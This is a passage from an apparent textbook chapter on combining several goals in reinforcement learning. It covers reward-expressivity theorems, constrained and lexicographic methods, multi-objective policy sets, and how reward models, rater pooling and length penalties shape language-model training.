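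Continuity implies that any harm is worth risking for any improvement if the probability of the harm is low enough. Suppose a customer prefers a safe delivery in 10 minutes to a safe delivery in 15, and prefers either to a delivery in which the robot kills someone. Then there must be some probability of death at which the customer finds a gamble between the 10-minute delivery and the fatal one exactly as good as the safe 15-minute delivery. At official US values for local travel time and risk of death, five minutes of one person's time is worth a risk of about 1 in 7.5 million. Someone who says that no saving of time could justify any risk of death rejects continuity.

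That view is understandable but hard to live by. Anyone who drives to a shop instead of ordering by post has probably accepted some small risk to other people for convenience. The case against continuity is stronger for a designer who treats death as a limit the robot must respect and doesn't want small savings, however many, to justify breaking it.

The condition on time, temporal indifference, rules out preferences about combinations of steps. Suppose a robot passes two junctions and should turn left at one and right at the other, in either order. At the second junction, turning right must earn more than turning left if the robot first turned left, and less if it first turned right. No Markov reward can do both unless the robot's description of its situation includes its first turn. Abel, Precup and colleagues gave an example of this type in their 2021 paper on what Markov rewards can express.

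In another of their examples, two policies differ only in what the robot would do at a junction it never reaches. The policies produce the same histories and earn the same rewards, so no reward function can rank one above the other. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by defining goals as preferences over what happens. A designer who cares how the robot would behave in an emergency has to include emergencies in training or inspect the policy in some other way.

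### Goods with no common scale

Completeness requires a verdict on every pair of options, even if the verdict is a tie. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that everyday values often don't allow this. In their example, a university must choose between two job candidates. One has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7.

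To add these scores, the university has to decide how many h-index points a teaching point is worth. The first candidate is 22 points ahead in research and 3 behind in teaching, so the choice depends on whether that number is above or below about 7.3. Walasek and Brown think there is no right answer, because no higher scale, such as "academic quality", measures both.

They follow the philosopher Ruth Chang in distinguishing incommensurable values from incomparable options. Two values are incommensurable if no common scale measures both. Whether two options are comparable depends on the respect in which someone compares them. The candidates, for example, are easy to compare as teachers or as researchers. Abel and colleagues, in their paper on the field's dogmas, cite Chang's remark that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass.

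A weighted sum can't represent a committee that remains undecided between two candidates after one of them improves slightly. If the committee had judged the candidates equal, it would prefer the first one after that candidate's h-index rose from 62 to 63. Giving the candidates equal scores therefore doesn't represent the committee's indecision, because any improvement with a positive weight breaks a tie.

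Walasek and Brown admit that it is hard to prove that no universal scale exists. They argue that many puzzling inconsistencies in people's choices are less surprising if people don't have one. They suggest that people compare ranks instead, which can lead to reversals like the circle of three routes. They leave out choices between gambles, which are central to the axioms.

Even if they are right, the university still has to appoint someone, and a robot still has to act. A designer can choose an arbitrary exchange rate, and training will work as usual. The trained policy's choices will then look like considered judgements, even though nobody had a reason for the rate they depend on.

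### If any single reward works, a weighted sum does

Suppose a designer has several measures and a rule for ranking policies by their average totals on them. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if no weighted sum of the measures ranks all policies as the rule does, then no other Markov reward does either, in the same environment and with the same discount factor.

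The proof uses the fact that a policy's average return is a sum over every combination of situation and action, in which each combination's reward is multiplied by how often the policy leads to it, with later occurrences counting for less. Every measure's average total is a sum of the same kind. The rule depends only on those totals, so it must rate two policies as equal if they have the same total on every measure, and a reward that matches the rule must do the same. Any sum that gives such policies equal values can be written as a weighted sum of the measures' totals plus a constant.

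Skalse and Abate compare this to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose each member of a group ranks gambles by average utility, and so does the group as a whole. If the group is also indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

The theorem excludes several rules that designers might want:

- Strict priorities, such as safety first and speed only to break ties. Any fixed weight on safety can be outweighed by speed if the difference in safety is small enough.
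- Worst-case rules, such as maximising the average number of parcels for the worse-served customer. Always serving Ann scores 0, always serving Ben scores 0, and tossing a coin scores 0.5. Under any weighted sum, the coin toss scores halfway between the other two policies, so it can't beat both.
- Counting how many targets a policy meets. As the robot gradually takes the steady route more often, its average time falls smoothly but the number of targets it meets jumps.
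- Limits, such as using as little energy as possible while averaging 20 minutes or less.

There are exceptions where the rule does no work. A limit that every policy meets, for example, can simply be left out.

The theorem also requires a match across all policies, including random ones. With a finite list of options, a large enough weight can produce the same choices as a strict priority. Suppose any two routes' crash risks are either equal or differ by at least 1 in a million, and their times differ by at most 20 minutes. If a crash counts for more than 20 million minutes, the safer route always scores higher. No weight is large enough if the differences in risk can be arbitrarily small.

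Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the problem is very different if the reward only has to make one policy the best. For any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation, some Markov reward does this. The designer could make the towpath the best route by rewarding the robot for taking it. But this reward doesn't specify how to trade minutes against energy, and it doesn't help the robot choose another route if the towpath floods. Skalse and Abate ask for the full ranking because learners in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies they do find.

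### A sure 5 or an even chance of 11

An even chance of 11 or nothing averages 5.5, so an ordinary learner prefers it to a sure 5, but many people would take the 5. Economists usually represent this caution with a utility that rises more and more slowly as the total grows, such as the square root. With the square root, the sure 5 scores 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66.

If each episode has only one payment, the designer can use its square root as the reward. This fails when an episode has several payments. One payment of 4 earns a reward of 2, while four payments of 1 earn a total reward of 4. The learner would prefer the four small payments, even though the total amount of money is the same.

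Skalse and Abate prove that no adjustment of this kind works in general. If two Markov rewards share a discount factor of at least 0.5 and rank every conceivable history in the same order, their returns differ only in their zero point and unit of measurement. The designer therefore can't keep the ranking of totals and also make the learner more cautious about gambles between them.

In a particular environment many histories are impossible, so a suitable reward may exist. For example, if the robot can never return to an earlier situation, it can be possible to tell from its current situation what it has earned so far. But the designer needs detailed knowledge of the environment to find such a reward, and the reward may not work in other environments.

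The same difficulty affects instructions about what an agent could do, which Skalse and Abate call modal tasks. One example is that the agent should always be able to return to its starting point. The delivery robot might satisfy this by keeping enough charge to get home, even if it never needs to go back early. If the designer knows the town's roads, the reward can penalise every combination of place and charge from which the robot would be stranded. But if a bridge closes, the reward no longer penalises the right combinations. Every modal task has a suitable reward in each environment, but no single reward suits all environments unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible.

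### Goals with different discount rates

A weighted sum at each step matches a weighted sum of the totals only if every measure has the same discount. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows what can happen otherwise. Each day an agent either works or plays. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5 per day, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

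| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table and again prefers to play first, so it puts off work every day and ends up with the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that this problem does not depend on the particular numbers. Suppose the combined ranking must meet the usual conditions for gambles, rank two options equally whenever they are equally good for every goal, and keep ranking plans the same way as time passes. Apart from some trivial cases, no combined ranking can meet all these conditions for every set of goals if the goals' discounts may differ. Some pairs of policies are equally good for work but not for play. On those pairs, the combined ranking depends only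 on play, so it must use play's discount. Other pairs are equally good for play but not for work, and there it must use work's discount. It can do both only if the two discounts are the same.

Letting each goal's weight shrink at that goal's own discount rate fixes this. If both weights start at 1, then on the second day play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while playing for another day first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan. It only needs to store one extra number for each goal.

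This makes the agent consistent by having it follow the first day's preferences on all later days, which may be undesirable if people's preferences change. Pitis therefore suggests letting the old weights fade. In an example where the agent gradually comes to value occasional play, a slow fade scores 3.16 out of a possible 3.20 by the first day's preferences, and the new preferences still take over eventually.

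### Is one reward enough?

These results bear on a dispute over whether a single reward is enough. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver and colleagues claimed that a single reward can represent weighted sums, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and they regarded methods with several rewards as solutions for special cases. *Scalar reward is not enough* replies that a single reward is the special case, since a method that handles any number of rewards can also handle one.

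The paper also argues from biology. Animals respond to hunger, thirst and pain through separate systems. The paper says the brain may contain something like a common currency, but its exchange rates change with the animal's condition, because food is worth more to a hungry animal. This is weaker evidence against a single reward than it seems, because a reward can depend on hunger if hunger is part of the situation, as it was in the Hungry Thirsty game.

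Learning about each goal separately has a practical advantage even when a weighted sum expresses the designer's current preferences perfectly, because priorities change. An agent that has learned this way can adapt quickly to new weights. One that has received only the sum may have to learn again, because it can't tell how much of the sum came from each goal.

The best reply to critics of what a reward can express is to let the reward depend on the whole history. The four classic conditions are then enough for a reward to express the designer's preferences, because the reward for each step can be the amount by which that step raises the history's utility. With the square-root score, going from a total of 0 to 1 earns 1, and going from 4 to 5 earns about 0.24. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the square root of the final total, so the agent is exactly as cautious as the designer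 intended.

Memory can't help when the ranking breaks one of those four conditions:

| Preference | Condition it breaks | Can memory repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Left at one junction, right at the other | temporal indifference | yes |
| A square-root score for the total | temporal indifference | yes |
| Goals with different discount rates | temporal indifference | yes |
| A limit on an average | independence | no |
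| The best average for the worse-served customer | independence | no |
| Strict priority for safety | continuity | no |
| Goods that nobody can compare | completeness | no |

Silver and colleagues' claim about attitudes to risk therefore holds for cautious scores like the square root, if the agent can keep track of its total. A single reward cannot express the critics' example of strict priorities, even if the agent has unlimited memory. Several rewards can express more preferences than one, but Bowling and colleagues point out that these extra preferences violate at least one of the conditions. Someone who finds all the conditions compelling will see little benefit in using several rewards.

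Some rewards require much more memory than others. For the square-root score, the agent needs to remember only its total so far. Even so, in a task with 1,000 situations and whole-number totals from 0 to 200, a learner that stores a value for each combination has 201,000 values to learn. If the reward depends on the full history, the number grows much faster. With two situations and three actions, there are six possible steps and about 60 million possible ten-step histories. A neural network doesn't need to store each history separately, but it still has to learn which parts of the past matter.

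Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest treating reward as one of several languages for describing goals. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, just as a word means nothing outside a language. It gets its meaning from the preferences it represents, and two different rewards can represent the same preferences, as when a designer adds potential-based shaping rewards.

On this view, a designer can compare languages by what they can express and how easy they are to compute with. Markov reward is popular partly because it supports dynamic programming, which calculates a situation's value from the values of the situations that can follow it. Abel and Ho list several languages that can express more than Markov reward, including limits, strict priorities, formal logic about the order of events, and short programs that calculate rewards. They mark limits as compatible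 with dynamic programming and strict priorities as incompatible.

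## Do limits, priorities or separate scores work better?

A designer can avoid fixing a single set of weights in advance by limiting one measure while optimising another, ranking the goals so that a lower one matters only when the higher ones tie, or training policies for many sets of weights and choosing between them afterwards. Someone must still decide on the limit, the ranking or the final policy.

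### Setting a limit and letting the weight adjust

In constrained reinforcement learning, the learner maximises one return while keeping the expected totals of the other measures within limits the designer sets. The delivery robot's task could be to use as little energy as possible while keeping its average delivery time to at most 20 minutes, and the designer wouldn't have to decide what a minute is worth. The best solution is to make one slow trip for every two steady ones, the same mixture as in the previous section, which uses an average of 450 Wh.

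The usual way to find this solution, the Lagrangian method, brings the weight back but adjusts it automatically. The learner trains on

cost = energy + λ × (minutes − 20)

where λ is a temporary weight on time, called the multiplier. After each trip or batch of trips, the weight changes by

new λ = λ + step × (average minutes − 20)

but never goes below zero. It rises while the robot breaks the limit and falls while there is slack. The book *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation".

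Suppose the robot always takes the route with the best combined score at the current weight, the weight starts at 0 and the step is 0.3. A slow trip is 10 minutes over the limit, which raises the weight by 3, while a steady trip is 5 minutes under, which lowers it by 1.5.

| Day | Weight before | Route | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | slow | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | slow | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | slow | 9 |
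| 4 | 9 | slow | 12 |
| 5 | 12 | steady | 10.5 |
| 6 | 10.5 | steady | 9 |
| 7 | 9 | slow | 12 |

The pattern repeats from day 4, with one slow trip for every two steady ones. A smaller step would keep the weight closer to 10 Wh per minute, the rate at which the two routes tie.

That rate is the shadow price of the limit, which is how much the robot would gain if the limit were relaxed by one unit. If the limit were 21 minutes, the robot could take the slow route on 40% of days and average 440 Wh, which saves 10 Wh. The shadow price changes with the limit. To average less than 15 minutes, the robot has to use the fast route on some days, and each minute cut from the average uses another 80 Wh. A limit of 30 minutes or more has a shadow price of zero, because the robot would meet it anyway.

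### Does the right weight always exist?

The weights can also be used to check the solution. A policy that meets the limit has an average time of 20 minutes or less, so the added term never raises its cost above the energy it uses. The lowest cost at any weight is therefore a lower bound on the energy that the robot needs to meet the limit. The lowest cost is 400 Wh at a weight of 5, 450 Wh at 10 and 400 Wh at 20. The mixture uses 450 Wh, which equals the highest of these bounds, so no policy that meets the limit can use less energy.

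The duality gap is the difference between the best bound and the best achievable result, and here it is zero. If the robot had to keep to one route, the best choice would be the towpath at 470 Wh, and the gap would be 20 Wh.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the gap is zero if the rewards are bounded and at least one policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). The steady route meets the second condition here, with 5 minutes to spare. The proof relies on the fact that, for any two policies and any proportion, there is a third policy whose expected totals lie between theirs in that proportion. Limits and weights therefore trace out the same Pareto front, so in principle a designer loses nothing by stating a limit.

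A rule that deliveries must never be late doesn't satisfy Slater's condition, which requires some policy to do strictly better than the limit, because no policy can make fewer than zero late deliveries. With this limit, the update rule could raise the weight on lateness but never lower it.

The result holds only approximately for neural networks. Paternain and colleagues show that the gap is at most proportional to the network's error in approximating the policies it would need. They also point out that many networks output only an average action, sometimes with a spread around it. Such a network can't represent "pass the obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time". The gap can also return when nobody knows exactly how the environment responds to actions, as *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*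 (2025) shows with a small example.

### Why the learner keeps switching

Even with no gap, the right weight isn't enough for the learner to find the right policy. At 10 Wh per minute, every mixture of the two routes earns the same reward, so the learner has no reason to take the slow route one day in three. If training stops at a random point in the cycle, there is a one in three chance that the robot will take 30 minutes on every trip. Otherwise it will take 15 minutes and use 50 Wh more per trip than the limit allows.

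Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that moves between three places. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of the two outer places and as much of the rest as possible in the centre, where it can't stay for two steps in a row. The agent can do this by tossing a coin at each step to choose between the two available moves. Suppose the reward is instead a weighted sum of the time spent in each place. If the centre has the largest weight, the best policy returns there every second step. If an outer place has the largest weight, the best policy is to stay there forever. If all three weights are equal, every policy scores the same.

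Real learners swing further than the perfect one in the table because a policy takes time to respond to a new weight. In one of these experiments, the weight on an outer place passed the switching point after about 382,000 rounds of practice, but the policy didn't change until about 390,000, and the weight kept rising in the meantime.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make use of the switching instead of trying to stop it. They train a policy that takes the current weight as an input, and they keep updating the weight after training. For the delivery robot, the weight would be a running record of how many minutes it is behind or ahead, and the robot would take the steady route whenever it had fallen too far behind. They prove that the long-run averages then meet the limits, with a main reward close to the best possible. When they tested this on a task with four regions to visit, all 100 runs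 met the requirements. The guarantee covers only averages over a long time, so a customer who orders once could still get a late delivery.

Often the designer needs a single policy that won't change after training. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, note that the usual guarantees cover only a policy drawn at random from all those produced in training, and that any one of these may break the limit badly. They add a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. In a simple version for the robot, the added penalty is half the square of the difference between the average time and 20 minutes. The best average is then 21 minutes with a weight of 9 and 19 minutes with a weight of 11. With the plain method, the same change in weight would move the best average from 30 minutes to 15. Lu, Lin and colleagues prove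 that the final policy comes close to the best one in two simplified settings. On larger simulated control tasks, their method did about as well as established constrained methods.

Another remedy is to use a controller that adjusts the weight according to the current violation and how fast it is changing, as well as the accumulated total, which reduces overshooting (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*). *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) warns that oscillation matters most where breaking a limit can damage equipment or endanger people. Oscillation gets worse when the limit must hold in every situation instead of on average and a neural network sets a separate weight for each situation, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

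### A test against hand-set weights

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) tested whether limits are easier to use than weights for controlling video-game characters. The agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker at least 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They first tried fixed penalties, using seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

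With only the marker requirement, all seven weights produced agents that met it, and many of these agents also navigated well. With the marker and lava requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations of weights produced an agent that met both and navigated well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations produced an agent that met them all and navigated well.

They then stated the requirements as limits and let the weights adjust. Each limit is a frequency, such as being in lava on at most 1% of steps, so the designer can choose it without knowing the scale of the main reward. The agent could meet any one of five limits and still do its task, but when given all five, it met them and stopped trying to reach the goal. Adding a sixth limit, which required the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes, solved this. Learning was faster still when failing to reach the goal also raised the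 weight on the main reward.

The method also failed when the researchers set an impossible limit, never touching the ground. The weight on that limit grew without end and training collapsed, so they made all the weights add up to 1.

This is good evidence that hand-tuning gets harder as requirements accumulate, but the comparison favours limits in two ways. Roy and colleagues judged success by whether the agent met thresholds, which is what the constrained method is designed to do. They also trained the agents with several limits for 10 million steps, but the agents with fixed weights for only 3 million. With a finer search or longer training, some fixed weights might have worked. The newer study by Lu and colleagues doesn't settle this, because it compares constrained methods only with one another.

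### Putting one goal strictly first

A designer who knows which goal matters more, but not by how much, can use lexicographic learning. The learner first finds the policies that do best on the top goal, then keeps those that do best on the second, and so on. The name comes from dictionaries, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. In each situation, the robot would keep only the actions tied for safest and choose the one that uses the least energy.

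Skalse and Abate proved that, apart from trivial cases, no Markov reward can rank all policies this way. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) ask what can replace it, starting from a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner. If a ranking of lotteries satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence but not necessarily continuity, each outcome can still have a utility, but it is a list of numbers instead of one. The ranking then compares the lotteries' averages for the first number and uses later numbers only to break ties.

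The first added condition, memorylessness, requires that an event which has already happened doesn't change how the possible futures rank, unless it makes them all equally good. The utility of a history is then the list of rewards for its first step plus a discounted version of the list for the rest. The second condition, "Safety First", makes one outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than none. If preferences among the safe outcomes still satisfy continuity, the utility needs only two numbers. The first is minus the probability of disaster, and the second is the reward, scaled down by that probability. For example, a reward of 10 followed by a 10% chance of disaster contributes 9 to the second number.

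An ordinary reinforcement-learning task with a finite number of situations and discounting always has a best policy that never needs to act at random, depends only on the current situation, and is best from every starting point. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that the same is true under priorities but may not be under limits. The robot with a 20-minute average limit has to randomise or keep count of its trips. Its best action can also depend on where it started. If two robots meet at a junction, each with its own 20-minute limit, the one from a distant depot may need the quick lane, while the one from a nearby depot has time for the cheaper lane. The researchers trace the difference between priorities and limits to independence, which limits violate and priorities satisfy.

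Priorities also work when no option meets a limit. If every available route carries some risk, none meets a limit of zero risk, but a learner with safety as its top priority can still take the safest route.

### The cost of never trading

Under a strict priority, a robot will accept any loss on a lower-ranked objective for the smallest gain on a higher-ranked one. Suppose safety ranks above energy use, and one route lowers the risk of a death by 1 in a billion but uses an extra 1,000 Wh. At 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, the robot would spend 30 cents on electricity for a risk reduction worth 1.4 cents at the official US value of a statistical life. It would also spend $30,000 for the same reduction. The robot will never leave its charger if every trip carries a little risk and staying parked carries none.

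Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priorities suit only goals that can't be traded off, and that such goals may be uncommon in practice. In one of their better examples, reaching a destination comes first and saving time second. Many policies reach the destination every time, so they tie on the first goal and the second decides between them. When the first goal depends on a probability that varies smoothly, exact ties are rare, and errors in the learner's estimates break even those.

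The designer can loosen the priority by having the robot ignore small differences in risk, but this can make its preferences circular if it compares routes in pairs. Suppose three routes have risks of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 in 10 million, the riskier routes use less energy, and the robot ignores any difference smaller than 1 in 10 million. It prefers the second route to the first and the third to the second because they use less energy, but it prefers the first to the third because that difference in risk is too large to ignore. The designer can avoid this by measuring each route's risk against the safest route. The robot then considers only the first two routes and takes the second. However, the designer has then in effect set a limit on risk and has to decide where it should be.

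### Learning many policies and choosing later

The designer can also postpone choosing a trade-off until after training. Multi-objective methods keep a separate score for each goal and produce a set of policies with different trade-offs. For the delivery robot, the options could be 30 minutes using 350 Wh, 15 minutes using 500 Wh or 10 minutes using 900 Wh. Someone can pick the 15-minute option without knowing that this implies a minute saved is worth between 10 and 80 Wh.

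Training a separate policy for every set of weights is slow, so a common alternative is a single network that takes the weights as an input, like the self-play driving policy described earlier. Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, say this helps when the user's preferences aren't known beforehand or change with circumstances. A robot might need speed in an emergency and efficiency in routine work. They also train the network on rewards that aren't weighted sums of the listed goals, because practice on these can teach it more about the environment. They report better results than earlier methods on a range of standard tasks, including when training covered only a few sets of weights.

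Covering every set of weights gets harder as the number of goals grows. In steps of 0.1, a designer would have to try 11 sets for two goals, 66 for three, 286 for four, 19,448 for eight and about 3.3 million for sixteen. A network can generalise between nearby weights, so it doesn't have to train on all of them, but *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park and Sung, 2025) notes that most standard tests have only two to four objectives. Real problems can have more, and the paper cites a jet engine controller with eight.

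Park and Sung reduce the number of scores during training by replacing them with fewer new ones, each a positively weighted sum of all the originals. A policy that is best for a positively weighted sum of the new scores is also best for a positively weighted sum of the originals, so it must be on the original Pareto front. They report that this worked better than other ways of compressing rewards during training, including on a task with sixteen objectives.

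This compression limits later choices. If the new scores all combine noise and battery wear in the same ratio, nobody can ask for less noise in return for more wear, because the program that combined them has already fixed how they trade off.

The user also has to choose a policy from the set. Park and Sung observe that researchers have paid far less attention to finding out what people want than to training the policies, and usually assume that the user will supply the weights. A user who can't supply them could compare pairs of policies instead, which is easy with three routes but much harder with hundreds of policies that differ in sixteen ways.

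### When is a threshold, an order or a menu easier to judge?

A threshold is easiest to choose when something outside the reward determines it, such as a battery's capacity, a delivery time promised in a contract or a legal speed limit. Chatbot developers also use limits for safety, as the next section describes. If nothing outside determines the number, a limit can hide a bad exchange rate as easily as a weight can. An average of 20 minutes has a shadow price of 10 Wh per minute, which values a customer's time at 18 cents an hour, even though the limit sounds reasonable. If a minute is worth 50 Wh, the robot should always take the steady route, and the limit wastes the equivalent of 200 Wh per trip. The designer can catch this by checking whether the final weight is a sensible exchange rate.

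Limits and weights also lead to different behaviour when conditions change. Suppose a flood closes the steady route and the towpath. With a 20-minute limit, the robot alternates between the slow and fast routes, and its average energy use rises from 450 to 625 Wh. With a fixed weight of 10, it takes the slow route every time and arrives after 30 minutes. The limit is better if 20 minutes was a promise to customers. If it was only a guess at a good balance, the weight may be better, because it lets the robot slow down when saving time takes more energy.

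A priority order is easier to judge than a weight when the top goal, such as reaching a destination, can be fully met in many ways. People may also agree on an order when they can't agree on a weight, but often nobody has tested that agreement. For example, someone who says safety comes before speed may still object to a robot that never leaves its charger because moving carries some risk.

A menu works best when there are few goals and the person choosing can see what each policy does. It also suits a robot with many owners, since each can choose differently. But it requires someone who has time to compare the options and will live with the result. If nobody measured the danger to children in the playground, the menu will omit it, as would a limit or a list of priorities.

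## How are several goals combined when language models are trained?

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then use reinforcement learning to shape how it answers. The prompt is the situation, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and most of the reward comes at the end, when a program or another model scores the whole answer. That score often adds up several of these terms:

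- Correctness: whether the final answer matches a known solution, or how many tests a piece of code passes.
- Ratings: how much people like the answer, or how much a model trained on their choices predicts they would.
- Safety: whether the answer could help someone do harm.
- Format: whether the reasoning and the final answer are where other software expects them.
- Length: how many tokens the answer takes.
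- Drift: how far the model has moved from the model it was before this stage of training.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists similar signals for ChatGPT and explains that their relative weights shape the final behaviour, but it doesn't give the weights. Research papers often give them. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), the reward in the first stage of training was 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format, so a correct answer in the wrong format earned nine times as much as a wrong answer in the right format.

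The drift penalty also has a weight, usually written β. Drift is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its original one. If the designer subtracts β × drift from the reward, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. An extra point of reward makes an answer about 7 times as likely relative to the others when β = 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1. With a small β, even a minor error in the other weights can therefore change the model's behaviour a great deal.

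### Exchange rates learned from choices

For qualities such as helpfulness, nobody has a formula. Developers instead show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and assumes that

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

When two answers have equal scores, each is predicted to receive half of the choices. With a lead of 1 point, the higher-scoring answer's predicted share is 73%, and with a lead of 2 points it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

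These scores contain implicit exchange rates. Suppose raters choose a correct answer over an otherwise similar wrong one 88% of the time, and choose an answer with 100 extra words over an otherwise similar shorter one 62% of the time. Correctness is then worth 2 points and 100 extra words are worth about 0.5. If the effects add up, 400 extra words make up for an error. Nobody chose that rate, and it can't be read off the reward model, which is a neural network with no separate weight for length. In practice, *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model that tends to prefer longer answers and added a separate length reward to counteract this.

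The scores also depend on what raters notice, because Bradley–Terry scores measure how predictably people choose rather than how much they care. Suppose raters spot a factual error only half the time, always reject the wrong answer when they do, and otherwise choose at random. They then choose the correct answer 75% of the time, which makes correctness worth 1.1 points. If 90% of them choose the answer with the neater layout, layout is worth 2.2 points. The reward model would then value a neat layout twice as much as correctness, although every rater might say that accuracy matters more.

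### Pooling raters who disagree

Developers usually train one reward model on all the raters' choices. Suppose 60% of raters like short answers best, then detailed ones, then padded ones. The other 40% like detailed answers best, then padded ones, then short ones. The developer collects the same number of choices for each pair of answer types.

| Pair | Share choosing the first |
|---|---|
| Short or detailed | 60% |
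| Short or padded | 60% |
| Detailed or padded | 100% |

The short answer wins 60% of its comparisons and the detailed one wins 70%. When every pair appears equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by their share of wins, so the detailed answer scores about 0.3 points higher than the short one. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of raters would choose the detailed answer over the short one, but 40% actually do.

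If the developer drops the padded answers from the data, the short answer ranks higher. The learned weighting of brevity against detail therefore depends on which other answers are in the comparison set, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed.

Pooling also hides how strongly people feel. If 55% of raters slightly prefer a blunt answer and 45% find it deeply upsetting, the blunt answer still scores 0.2 points higher. A separate reward model for each group would keep the disagreement visible, but the developer would have to decide how much weight to give each group.

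### The price of a longer answer

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Extra reasoning can improve accuracy, but it takes time and computation, so developers often subtract a fixed amount λ from the reward for each token. In *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025), the model therefore maximises Acc(L) − λL, where Acc(L) is the accuracy with L tokens of reasoning, and the best length is the point where one more token adds exactly λ to the accuracy.

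Suppose accuracy is 0.8 × (1 − e^(−L/1000)), so it rises quickly at first and levels off at 80%.

| Price per token (λ) | Best length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2,079 tokens | 70% |
| 0.0002 | 1,386 tokens | 60% |
| 0.0004 | 693 tokens | 40% |
| 0.0008 or more | 0 tokens | 0% |

With the smallest token penalty, 1,000 tokens lower the reward as much as a drop of ten percentage points in accuracy. If those tokens cost the developer a tenth of a cent to generate, this weight implies that a correct answer is worth one cent. Most developers would probably consider that too low, but it is hard to notice when the weight is written as 0.0001. In the last row, the model stops reasoning altogether, like the delivery robot that stays on its charger.

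Real models can respond gradually to changes in a penalty's weight. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) describes two models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, trained with length penalties of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. On the training problems, raising the penalty cut the number of tokens by up to half while accuracy stayed at its starting level. Smaller penalties saved fewer tokens, but accuracy improved. The trade-off moved steadily in one direction, so a developer could train several versions and offer users a choice.

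A simpler penalty is to cut off any answer that exceeds a fixed length and give it no reward. *DLER* (2025) reports that this penalty, combined with several changes to the training method, made answers over 70% shorter on average without losing accuracy. The longer answers evidently contained a lot of reasoning that the models didn't need.

*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) warns that a high penalty on length can push the reward for a long correct answer towards zero. Training then makes long correct answers less likely, and accuracy collapses once answers are too short for the model to solve the problem.

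Some methods change the length penalty during training. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one by Su and Cardie that adjusts the penalty in real time according to the model's accuracy, which resembles the multiplier in the Lagrangian method. *Not All Tokens Matter* proposes rewarding longer answers until accuracy stops improving and only then penalising length. The paper argues that a fixed penalty sacrifices accuracy, but its derivation shows only that a model trained with a penalty stops lengthening its answers before the last small gain in accuracy. The model should stop there if the penalty is set correctly. A schedule that ends with the same penalty has the same best length, so any advantage must come from helping the model learn.

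Changing when the length penalty is applied can also help the model learn. *Length Value Model* (2026) replaces a single penalty at the end with a prediction, updated at every token, of how much more the model will write. The model can then learn which step made the answer long. Using this prediction as a penalty changes the training objective, whereas using it for reward shaping changes only how the model learns.

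### How group normalisation changes the weights

A popular training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. Each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. The standard deviation measures how far apart the rewards are, so dividing by it gives every group roughly the same spread of advantages.

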